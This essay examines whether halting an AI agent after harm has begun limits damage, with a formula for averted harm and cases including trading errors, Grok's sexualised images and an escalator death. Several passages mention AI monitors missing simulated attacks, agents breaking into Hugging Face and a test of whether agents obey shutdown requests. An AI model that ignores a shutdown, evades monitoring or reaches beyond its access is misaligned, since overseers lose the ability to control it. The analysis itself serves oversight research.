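# Stopping an AI system after harm has begun: when a late stop limits the damage

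## What is a late stop, and what is in dispute?

A late stop is a halt that takes effect after an AI system's harmful actions have begun. Whether late stops are useful has become a practical question because lawmakers are writing stop mechanisms into law. The EU AI Act calls for a stop button in high-risk systems, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. Critics object that such systems can do their harm before anyone reaches the button. Supporters answer that a late stop still cuts the harm short. Much of the dispute depends on when the harm occurs relative to the stop, so it helps to begin with a timeline.

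### The timeline of a stop

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, to pay its suppliers. The agent has 400 invoices to pay and sends a payment every six seconds. It has misread the list by one line, so each payment goes to the next supplier down. A clerk notices after ten minutes.

| Stage | Time | What happens | Wrong payments so far |
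|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 9:00 | The first wrong payment leaves | 1 |
| Detection | 9:10 | A clerk sees that a supplier has received someone else's money | about 100 |
| Decision | 9:14 | A supervisor rules out a false alarm and decides to halt the agent | about 140 |
| Command | 9:15 | An administrator revokes the agent's access to the payment system | about 150 |
| Actual halt | 9:16 | The revocation takes effect and the agent sends nothing more | about 160 |
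| Aftermath | from 9:16 | The bank goes on processing what it has already received | about 160 |

The stopping time, τ, runs from onset to actual halt, which here took 16 minutes. Only the last minute was spent waiting for the button to take effect. A button that worked instantly would have prevented about ten payments, whereas a clerk who spotted the error at 9:01 could have prevented about ninety.

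Real organisations face similar delays. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that at OpenAI, an automated monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the paying company took a full half hour after its clerk's discovery, it would decide at 9:40, when the last invoice would have gone out anyway. OpenAI says it is working towards shutdowns that need no human decision in severe cases. Detection can also fail outright. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring, according to Axios, the monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 every time.

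Seeing the harm does not guarantee that anyone will decide to stop it either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI and other technologies, describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where an escalator caught a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee then pressed it, and the man died ten days later. That July, after the transit authority had campaigned for people to use the button, the same escalator trapped another rider, and someone stopped it within about two minutes.

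After the halt the agent does nothing, but its payments may still be being processed. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* discusses a similar case and notes that stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so the business must find out which payments are pending, which have gone through and which it can still recall. Residual harm is harm that occurs after the halt because of what the system did beforehand.

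An agent can outpace its supervisor because of how developers build it. Perez defines an agentic system as one that is technically able to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Developers give it direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services. A language model produces a request, such as "send this payment", an ordinary program executes it and returns the result, and the model produces the next request. This loop can run without anyone reading the steps, and a company can run many copies at once. A person who wants to follow along has to read each step, understand it and compare it with what should have happened. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The same design also lets people intervene, because the program that executes the requests is conventional software,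 and whoever controls its passwords and connections can cut off its access whatever the model produces.

### Control in name only

The objection to late stops is fundamentally about control, though it is the agent's speed that raises it. Controlling a process means being able to change how it turns out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which safeguards fail, lists what a human reviewer needs for that: good enough evidence to act on, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to change the outcome. Without them, approval becomes "largely formal". A person with a stop button for a fast agent has the authority, but the evidence arrives as the harm itself, and the time to assess it runs out before the person knows it has started. If the harm is already complete, the person can't change the outcome either, however well the button works. If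 the agent had emptied the company's account in a single transfer at 9:00, the clerk who pressed the button at 9:10, or even at 9:01, would have stopped a system that had already finished.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified anyone. Their position is only partly comparable to that of someone making a late stop, because they gave approval beforehand and were not trying to halt anything. But they too had formal authority and too little time to learn what they needed to use it well. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not be effective where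 agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and that rollbacks need a clearly defined safe state to return to.

A critic can go further and argue that a nominal button does harm. Perez draws on Ben Green's study of 41 policies for human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform. The person at the button may also become what legal scholars call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame without having had control. On this view, the trouble with the clerk's button began before 9:00, on the day the company let the agent pay invoices unsupervised because the button existed.

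### The damage-limitation reply

Everything in the objection hangs on the harm being done by the time anyone presses. In the payment case it is not done at 9:10; about a quarter of it is. The reply starts from there:

1. When the stop takes effect, harm is still under way: left alone, the system would do more of it.
2. The stop ends the system's contribution to the harm.
3. Therefore the total harm, and people's exposure to the system, are smaller than they would have been without the stop.

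IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a kill switch as a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage. Judging how much damage a stop prevents requires a comparison with the same run left alone, and so an estimate of when the harmful activity would have ended without a stop. This is its natural end, T. For the payment agent, T comes at 9:40, after 40 minutes, when the invoices run out. The stop at 9:16 prevents about 240 wrong payments and shortens the suppliers' exposure from 40 minutes to 16.

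The argument almost works as stated, but it needs three further assumptions. First, ending the system's contribution must also slow or end the growth of the harm, which it won't do if the harm now grows on its own. Second, no other copy of the agent with the same fault can take over the queue, since that would only delay the remaining payments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre addresses this kind of problem when it advises, as Gulf News reports, that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes. Third, the stop must not do more harm than it prevents. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it.

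Even if all that is granted, people tend to conclude more from the reply than it supports. It concludes only that a late stop is better than none, a claim so weak that a halt at 9:39 satisfies it by preventing just ten of 400 payments. It also assumes that the agent is already running. If a company would never have switched the agent on without a stop button to point to, a late stop may be worse than no button. This is the critic's complaint about false legitimacy, and the reply doesn't answer it.

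The claim that a late stop substantially limits harm is about quantity. Most people would consider holding back 240 of 400 payments substantial. But the amount of harm prevented depends on how fast the agent was doing harm, how long it would have continued and how quickly the company reacted, and someone has to measure or estimate these in each case. The three-line argument allows for a stop that is worth having even though it prevents almost no harm.

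Whether a stop button is adequate oversight is a separate question, because it concerns the whole arrangement around the agent. The company could save its 240 payments and still have no good answer when the 160 unpaid suppliers ask why the agent could pay an account that nobody had matched to a name. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to exercise independent judgement. A button supplies none of these except, perhaps, a form of authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for human oversight, but its open questions include which monitoring and intervention capabilities effective oversight needs, and what regulators or designers should do where meaningful oversight is not achievable. A late stop could be substantially better than nothing and still leave these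 questions unanswered.

### Prevention and damage limitation

Safety engineers have long distinguished between preventing a harm and limiting one that has begun, two jobs that the kill-switch debate tends to merge. They usually illustrate the difference with a bow-tie diagram. In CCPS and EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from two process-safety bodies, the knot is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Threats that could lead to it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. Prevention barriers sit between the threats and the top event. Mitigation barriers, on the right, reduce the scale of the consequences and sometimes stop them altogether. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* uses the example of a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine, where the threats include ignition sources and heat, and the consequences include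 injury and the loss of the ship. Removing ignition sources is prevention, while a sprinkler system would count as mitigation.

For the payment agent, the top event is the first wrong payment. The left side of the diagram includes a check that the account number matches the supplier's name and a rule that the agent may not pay a changed account without a person's approval. The late stop belongs on the right, next to the bank's recall procedure. If someone pressed the same stop button at 8:59, before the first wrong payment, it would belong on the left. Its place therefore depends on when people can be expected to use it, regardless of how the manufacturer labels it.

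Much of the published argument about kill switches concerns only prevention, the left-hand side of the diagram. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* looks at cases from 2026 in which AI models reached or attacked outside systems, and argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented them. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether a quicker halt would have made them smaller. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts expect kill switches to be ineffective in preventing catastrophic harm. Supporters invite this criticism when they promise prevention. Lieu (2026), the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, asked in *AI is already too powerful* for a kill switch "before disaster strikes", although such a device will often only be able to limit harm that has already begun.

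Designers of factory machinery settled the role of the emergency stop decades ago. *Safety of machinery* (2010), or ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers the design of safe machines in general, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. Both define the emergency stop as a function meant to "avert arising or reduce existing hazards", so the definition covers both sides of the bow tie. Designers must still begin by making the machine itself less dangerous. An earlier edition of ISO 12100 gave the reason: features inherent in the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas guards may fail and users may ignore instructions (ISO, 2003). Next come guards and protective devices, together with a group of "complementary" measures that includes the emergency stop, as the manufacturer IDEC explains. Warnings and instructions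 come last. ISO 13850 forbids designers to use the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding. Its first edition had the same rule and called the stop a "backup measure" (ISO, 1996).

The damage-limitation reply can support a position close to this one. ISO requires the stop on most machines but does not let designers rely on it. The analogy has limits. ISO 12100 counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm, so the misdirected payments would fall outside it. ISO also wants the emergency stop to be safe enough that the person pressing it need not weigh the effects, and few operators of AI systems could promise their staff that. A supervisor who has to ask what else will stop working if the agent is stopped takes longer to decide, which increases τ.

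ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Whether an AI system resembles such a machine depends on its harm profile, the way total harm grows with time after onset. Accumulating harm, like the run of wrong payments, grows until the system stops. A one-shot irreversible action is a single act that does all its harm when it happens and that nobody can undo, such as a transfer of the account's whole balance to someone who has since spent it. A cascade spreads from one affected person or system to others without further action by the AI system that began it, as when an unpaid supplier cannot pay its own suppliers, who then cannot pay theirs.

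## How can the harm averted by a late stop be measured?

The supplier-payment agent had sent 160 wrong payments when it was stopped and would otherwise have sent 400, so the stop prevented 60% of them. That figure is easy to calculate because every wrong payment counts the same, the queue had a known length, and stopping the agent had no downsides. Real cases usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions, so a general formula needs a term for each.

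### From total harm to the averted share

Let H(t) be the total harm by time t, counted from onset in whatever unit suits the case: dollars, deleted files, hours of lost service. Harm that has happened stays on the account, so H(t) can rise or level off but can't fall. Without a stop, the system acts until its natural end, T, and the total is H(T). With a stop at τ, the total has three parts:

total harm with the stop = H(τ) + R + C

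H(τ) is the harm done before the halt and R is the residual harm after it. C is the harm that stopping itself does, for instance the late fees on genuine invoices that nobody pays while the agent is off. The harm averted is the difference between the two totals:

harm averted = H(T) − H(τ) − R − C

Dividing by H(T) gives the averted share:

s = (H(T) − H(τ) − R − C) / H(T)

An s of 0.6 means the stop prevented 60% of the harm, and an s of 0 means it made no difference. If C is large enough, the top line turns negative, and the company would have done better not to stop the agent.

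H(T) must include the full run's aftermath too. Counting the late consequences of the stopped run, but counting the full run's harm only up to T, understates the harm the stop averted.

Disaster agencies already do this subtraction. FEMA's *Loss Avoidance Study* (2009) looked at 92 flood-prone properties in Wisconsin that local governments had bought for about $11 million and cleared of buildings. The agency estimated the damage later floods would have done if the buildings had still been standing, then subtracted the actual damage, which was zero because the buildings were gone. It put the avoided losses at $14.5 million.

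The formula also shows how much harm delay adds. The slope of H at τ is the rate at which harm is growing when the stop takes effect, so it is roughly the harm that one more second would have added. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a blog post about running AI features, calculates this rate for an agent that calls a paid service 50 times a second at five cents a call, which comes to $2.50 a second. Multiplying the rate by the time between the decision to stop and the actual halt gives the minimum cost of any such incident. The true cost is higher because the agent was also running before anyone noticed the problem.

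### The same stop at two speeds

Suppose an agent has 10,000 payments of $100 to make, all to the wrong people, and sends two a second. Without a stop, it would finish in 5,000 seconds and lose $1,000,000. Someone stops it at 600 seconds, after it has sent 1,200 payments and lost $120,000. If R and C are zero, the stop has averted $880,000 and s is 0.88. Another second of delay would have cost $200.

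Now let the agent work ten times faster, and let the people around it take the same ten minutes.

| | 2 a second, 10,000 payments | 20 a second, 10,000 payments | 20 a second, no fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end, T | 5,000 seconds | 500 seconds | unknown |
| Lost by 600 seconds | $120,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Lost without a stop | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000 more every second |
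| Averted share, s | 0.88 | 0 | depends on T |

In the middle column, the agent finishes 100 seconds before the stop, so the stop averts nothing. In the right-hand column, the agent is just as fast and has caused ten times the slow agent's loss by the time it is stopped, but the stop still prevents all the loss that would have come after the tenth minute.

When harm grows at a steady rate and R and C are zero, s is 1 − τ/T. The agent's speed affects s only through T, because a faster agent finishes a fixed task sooner. Human reaction time affects s only as part of τ. A critic who compares the agent's speed with human reflexes will dismiss the stops in both the middle and right-hand columns. The critic will be right about the middle one, but the right-hand one may be the most valuable of the three. The same comparison can also make a useless stop look useful, since a guard who reacts within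 three seconds is too late for a task that takes two.

When a system does harm over a series of actions, the blog post's multiplication of rate by delay is a better guide than its main rule, that "a feature whose containment time exceeds its blast time has no kill switch". The post puts the blast time of anything that writes to an outside system without an undo at milliseconds, so under the rule the slow agent's ten-minute stop is worthless, although it keeps $880,000 in the account. The rule suits a system that does all its harm in its first action.

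Process engineers also compare a stop with a deadline, but theirs is earlier than T. *Process Safety Time*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Designers want the shutdown to finish within that period, so a late stop has by definition missed their deadline. T is less strict, because a stop that comes halfway to it still averts some harm.

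### Is stopping late ever worse than not stopping?

Supporters of stop buttons have an argument that seems to make this measurement unnecessary. They say total harm cannot fall with time, so H(τ) cannot exceed H(T). A late stop therefore leaves the company no worse off than no stop, whatever the agent was doing and however fast. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. If one option does at least as well as another in every possible case, and better in some, a decision-maker can choose it without knowing which case is real.

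Residual harm doesn't defeat the argument, because it appears in both totals. The payments waiting at the bank when the agent halts, for example, would have gone through without a stop as well. C is the problem, because it arises only when someone stops the system. The argument holds if C is zero, but otherwise stopping is worse in some cases, and then it matters which case is the real one. Perez points out that C can be above zero even for older machines, since an abrupt halt can injure people on an escalator or make a chemical plant release the gas that its operators were trying to contain.

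Suppose that halting the payment agent costs the company $20,000 in late fees and overtime. The slow agent loses $200 a second, so the stop pays for itself only if it prevents at least 100 seconds of further payments. After 4,900 seconds, it would be cheaper to let the agent finish, but a supervisor who doesn't know how long the list is can't tell whether that point has passed.

A false alarm is worse, because the agent is paying the right people, H(T) is zero, and the stop costs $20,000 and prevents nothing. The averted share s is then undefined, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero. An average of s over real incidents therefore leaves out every false alarm, and with them a good part of what stopping costs. Perez wants stopping rules to account for the risk of stopping too much as well as too little, but s alone covers only the latter.

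A late stop is still at most C worse than no stop, which is a weaker claim but a useful one. If the company can pause its payment run for an hour and lose almost nothing, C is close to zero and the dominance argument is nearly right. The argument is weakest for systems that many other things depend on.

### The natural end is an estimate

After an incident, the company can count H(τ) from its logs, and R and C usually become clear in time. H(T) never becomes clear, because it is the harm that would have occurred without the stop. Someone has to estimate this counterfactual, and that person often has a reason to want the stop to look good.

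T is the earliest time at which the harm would have ended without the stop, which may be before the task is finished. The slow agent would have taken 5,000 seconds to finish its list, which gives an s of 0.88. The same stop by the supervisor at the same moment can also give a lower s. If the account held only $500,000, the money would have run out after 2,500 seconds, and s drops to 0.76. If the bank's fraud desk would have blocked the account after 20 minutes, the loss without a stop would have been $240,000, and s drops to 0.5.

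With no fixed task the estimate can go almost anywhere. Here is the fast agent again, losing $2,000 a second until someone stops it at ten minutes:

| Assumed natural end | Loss without a stop | Loss averted | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $1.8 million | $0.6 million | 0.33 |
| 1 hour | $7.2 million | $6.0 million | 0.83 |
| 24 hours | $172.8 million | $171.6 million | 0.99 |

The company lost $1.2 million in every row. The last row is unrealistic for most firms, which would have run out of money long before, but the formula allows it. As T grows, s approaches 1 whatever τ is, so someone who assumes that the agent would have run for a day can credit a stop that took an hour with averting 96% of the harm. An honest report would give the loss at the stop, which doesn't depend on T, and would calculate s for both the shortest plausible T and the likeliest. If the stop looks worthwhile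 only at the likeliest T, the case for it depends on that estimate being right.

The floods in FEMA's study had happened, and river gauges had recorded them, so the agency had to model only the damage the water would have done to buildings that were no longer there. Even so, it warned that an error of half a foot in the height of a building's ground floor could change the damage figure significantly. For some properties, the dates on which people had reported flooding didn't match the river's recorded flow, and the analysts had to consider whether the dates were wrong or the water had come from somewhere else. The harm averted by stopping an AI agent is harder to measure because the stop cuts off the hazard itself, so analysts must also estimate what the agent would have gone on to do.

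Perez's study gives some idea of how far such judgements can diverge. He had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify some 1,400 reported AI incidents. Before he resolved their disagreements, the models agreed in 80% of the retained cases on what kind of stop, if any, had occurred, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Two human experts might agree more often, but feasibility is a cruder question than the value of T, so a precise s for an open-ended task deserves suspicion.

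### Deciding when the harm profile is unknown

The supervisor at the payment company has to decide before any of these figures exist. She doesn't know whether the alarm is real, how long the agent would go on, or whether the harm is growing steadily. She can still compare rough estimates of the remaining harm a stop could prevent if the alarm is real (D) and the loss from stopping (C). If p is the chance that the alarm is real, stopping is worth it on average when p × D is greater than C.

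For the slow agent at 600 seconds, D is $880,000 and C is $20,000, so stopping is worthwhile if p is above about 2.3%. A supervisor who thinks the alarm has only a 5% chance of being real should still stop the agent.

Suppose the alarm is equally likely to be real or false and an investigation takes four minutes. She then does better to halt the agent and investigate afterwards, though investigating first may feel more responsible. If she investigates first and the alarm is false, she saves the $20,000 that a needless stop would have cost, which is worth $10,000 on average. If the alarm is real, the agent sends another $48,000 to the wrong people in the meantime, an average loss of $24,000. The answer changes if stopping is expensive, the agent is slow or a check takes only a few seconds. It also depends on D, which contains the same guess about T as before. D may also include a single irreversible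 act, which could happen before the stop, or harm that grows exponentially, in which case each minute of checking allows more harm than the last.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule also favors pausing when in doubt, since an alarm that staff cannot rule out in time leads to a pause. That makes sense when D is unknown and possibly very large. But according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects something worrying, so an hour can pass before anyone has to act.

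Stopping the slow payment agent after an hour leaves $720,000 lost and an s of 0.28. The fast agent with 10,000 payments would have finished more than 50 minutes before that. OpenAI wrote the rule for training, testing and using its own models, where trouble may build up over longer periods. According to Axios, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If so, an hour would have been short enough, but this is a counterfactual estimate from the company whose monitoring is in question. A fixed limit of 30 minutes depends on the assumption that T is much longer.

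Monitoring also costs money when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Because s describes a single incident, it excludes this ongoing cost, so anyone deciding whether to pay for a shorter τ has to add it separately.

### Timing the stop in advance

A company can measure the last part of τ before anything goes wrong, which it can't do with T. This part is the activation delay, the time between someone giving the command to stop and the system's last action. Few companies seem to know theirs. The blog post describes how the delay builds up when the stop is a setting that the agent's software looks up over a network. Copying the new setting to other regions takes one to three seconds. A cache, which stores a recent copy to save time, may keep serving the old setting for 30 to 60 seconds. The software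 may check for changes only once a minute. Engineers chose these defaults for good reasons unrelated to emergencies, but together they can add about two minutes, which costs $24,600 at the slow agent's rate and $246,000 at the fast one's.

The post recommends a quarterly drill in which staff press the switch at a quiet time, measure how long the agent takes to stop, and record the result in the emergency instructions. The person on call then knows when to stop waiting and try something else. If the recorded time is 45 seconds and the agent is still active after 60, the switch has failed.

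Factories have measured stopping time for decades. The *Machine Guarding eTool* from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, gives a formula for how far a light curtain, a sensor that stops a press when a hand breaks its beam, must be from the danger. The designer adds the stopping time of the press, the response times of the controls and the sensor, and an allowance for brake wear, then multiplies the total by the speed of a hand, assumed to be 63 inches per second. If the times add up to a third of a second, the curtain must be at least 21 inches away, plus an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the sensor detects it. Under *29 CFR 1910.217(h)*, a US federal rule on certain power presses, someone must adjust or repair the press if its stopping time increases by more than 10% or 10 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

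Stopping times lengthen as equipment ages. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses the common rule that an industrial shutdown should use less than half the time available before the hazard. He calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and calculates that it leaves room for the response to slow by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. He would rather have engineers estimate the slowdown for each component, then check that the actual slowdown stays within it, testing often at first and less often once the results support the estimate. The blog post reports a similar drift in software, as one team adds a cache, another adds a retry, and nobody times the whole path again.

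A drill can also make the switch look faster than it is. If the agent's software checks for changes once a minute and the tester happens to press the button just before a check, the stop looks almost instant. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* cites an industrial standard under which measurements may serve only as a plausibility check on a worst-case calculation. The company should therefore add up the longest delay at each step and use drills to check whether it has missed a step.

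All of this assumes that the agent stops when told to. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests that assumption by inserting a shutdown request into recorded agent tasks and checking whether the agent halts. The agent can verify a digital signature on the request, so a refusal is harder to excuse as caution about a forged order. Developers can repeat the test on new models and compare the results. If the slow payment agent obeyed in nine runs out of ten and otherwise finished its task, the expected share of harm averted would fall from 0.88 to about 0.79. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stricter "stand-down drill", in which the organisation confirms that the agent has lost its access and is doing nothing, and also tests agents working as a team.

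Even a perfect drill of this kind times only the end of the process. The clerk with the 400 invoices took ten minutes to notice anything. To measure that delay, the company would have to plant a harmless wrong payment without warning the staff and start timing at that point.

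## How much does a late stop save when harm accumulates?

The damage-limitation reply is stronger for accumulating harm than for any other profile, because accumulating harm by definition stops growing when the system stops. It takes two forms. One is many separate harms added together, as with the misdirected supplier payments. It may be impossible to recall payment 160, but stopping the agent still prevents payment 161, and each minute saved spares about ten more suppliers. The other is harm to a single victim whose exposure keeps growing, such as someone breathing fumes from a leak. In that case, stopping a minute earlier may make no difference, or it may save the person's life.

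### One victim and a threshold

The two escalator accidents at Davis station in Somerville were of this second kind. In the February accident, according to Perez, more than twenty minutes passed before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and during that time the shirt of the trapped man, Steven McCluskey, tightened around his throat. Мой ГОРОД's *Мужчина застрял на эскалаторе и погиб*, a second-hand account on a Kazakh news site, reports that he lost consciousness within minutes and had no pulse when the employee reached him. It also says he died at the scene, whereas Perez says he died ten days later, so its details should be treated with caution. But a person whose neck is compressed by clothing would be expected to lose consciousness within minutes.

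In the July accident, someone stopped the escalator within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) probably describes the same accident. The rider's clothing caught near the bottom, the person ahead hit the emergency stop, and the rider had a hand injury. Comparing the two accidents can't show how much the quicker stop helped, because clothing around the throat is far more dangerous than a trapped hand. But they do show why time matters differently here than in the payment case.

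Suppose that a person trapped in the escalator suffers little lasting harm for the first five minutes and fatal harm after that. Cutting the stopping time from twenty minutes to ten halves the exposure but doesn't save the person, while cutting it from six minutes to four does. The steady-rate formula, 1 − τ/T, doesn't account for this threshold. If the escalator would otherwise have run for half an hour, the formula implies that a stop at twenty minutes averts a third of the harm, although by then the person can no longer be saved.

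This weakens the reply's claim that shorter exposure is a benefit in itself. Shorter exposure helps a victim only if it keeps them from crossing another threshold. There may be several thresholds, such as one for injury and a later one for death, and a bystander can't see any of them. That is a reason to press the button at once. Even a stop that comes too late to prevent the injury lets rescuers reach the person and protects the next rider.

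When many people are exposed, their thresholds usually differ. If a leak reaches 100 workers and their thresholds are spread evenly between ten minutes and an hour, two more workers cross theirs every minute during that period. The total harm then rises steadily, as it does with the wrong payments, although each worker's harm comes in one jump.

### Minutes: two trading errors

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated trading system cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the loss to a technician who failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held an old routine that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The routine had originally counted the shares traded and stopped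 when the customer's order was filled. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the routine, so when the market opened, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled, and Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

That is almost 1,500 trades a second and an average loss of about $10 million a minute. The average is rough because Knight's final loss also depended on the prices at which it got rid of the unwanted shares.

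Almost immediately after the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted holdings grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic halt at that limit would have acted within about a second. But nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued.

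The team made matters worse when it tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New customer orders then set off the old routine on those servers too. The loss therefore probably didn't grow at a steady rate, though the SEC doesn't say when the team made this change or how much it cost. A repair to a running system can speed up the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Disconnecting the system requires no diagnosis, and at the average rate of loss, doing so five minutes after the opening would have kept the loss to about $50 million. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

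Without the stop, the old routine would have run until something outside it intervened, because it had lost the counter that would have ended it. Knight's money or its trading partners' patience would have run out before trading closed at four in the afternoon, by which time the total loss at the same rate would have been about $4 billion. A cautious assumption is that someone outside the firm would have cut the routine off after an hour. Even then, the stop averted about $150 million, and s is 0.25.

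Citigroup's London trading arm lost about a tenth as much on a far larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, allows the whole amount to be accounted for:

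| What happened to the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Limits in the order-entry system blocked them | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled them at 9:10:30 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4 billion |

The first two rows are prevention, because those orders never reached the market. The next two are late stops, and software made by far the larger one. The trader saved only part of the $443 billion, because the automatic limits had also stopped orders. Those limits had gaps. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket, which would have cancelled the entire order, but the London desk had no such limit.

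The $24.6 billion that the trader cancelled is the value of the shares, not the loss averted. Citigroup lost $48 million on the shares it sold, or about 3.4% of their value. At that rate, selling the rest would have cost roughly $840 million more. The figure could have been higher, because heavier selling pushes prices down further, or lower, because falling prices would have triggered more suspensions.

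The natural end may also have been much earlier, because a monitoring team emailed colleagues about the orders at 9:31. If that email had led someone to stop the selling, the trader's cancellation would have averted only about twenty minutes of it. Selling had lasted nearly 14 minutes and cost about $3.5 million a minute, so the saving would have been about $70 million and s would be 0.6. Nobody answered the email, and the team followed up four hours later, so the true saving was probably larger.

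The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's financial-stability regulator, criticises two teams that should have raised the alarm. One team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The other team was covering for absent colleagues and didn't react to 284 alerts about unusually large orders. According to the FCA, that team's staff were meanwhile calling trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. The trader who made the mistake spotted it at 9:07, then needed several attempts and three and a half minutes to cancel the order. At the average rate of loss, those minutes account for about $12 million, a quarter of the total.

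### Days and years: Grok and Robodebt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images on the social network X over a period of days, so stopping it did not require a quick reaction. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person, and its account would post the result publicly. Requests surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

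There are two estimates of how many of these were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the eleven days to 8 January and included men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The higher figure reflects a wider definition, a longer period and a different method. Even the lower figure comes to 200,000 images a day.

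X's restrictions came in stages. Conger and colleagues date the first to 8 January, when X limited image generation to paying users, though *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, gives 9 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced measures on 14 January to stop the chatbot from undressing real people. These applied to paying users as well, but The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that they weren't yet working.

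AI Forensics found that 53% of the Grok images it sampled on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, so some safeguard must have been working by about the time of the announcement.

The paywall was a partial stop, and the brief allows a rough estimate of its effect. Verified users, broadly those who pay, had made 22% of the images before the paywall. If they carried on as before and everyone else stopped, the paywall cut the flow of images by 78%. If demand had otherwise held steady, that would have prevented about 780,000 sexualised images of women over the five days before the next restriction. If demand had already fallen by half as the craze faded, it would have prevented about 390,000. The averted share for the period up to that restriction is therefore between 0.17 and 0.28.

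Both figures may be too high, because they were calculated as if the people shut out by the paywall stopped making images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people make images without paying. Euronews (2026) reports that on 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Images made privately don't automatically reach X's public feed, which reduces exposure, but they can still harm the people they depict.

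Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years before it was stopped. From 2015, the government used automated data-matching to recover welfare payments. The tax office recorded people's annual incomes, but benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight, so the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and lawfully claimed benefits in the second half appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The system treated the benefits as overpaid, and the person had to prove otherwise.

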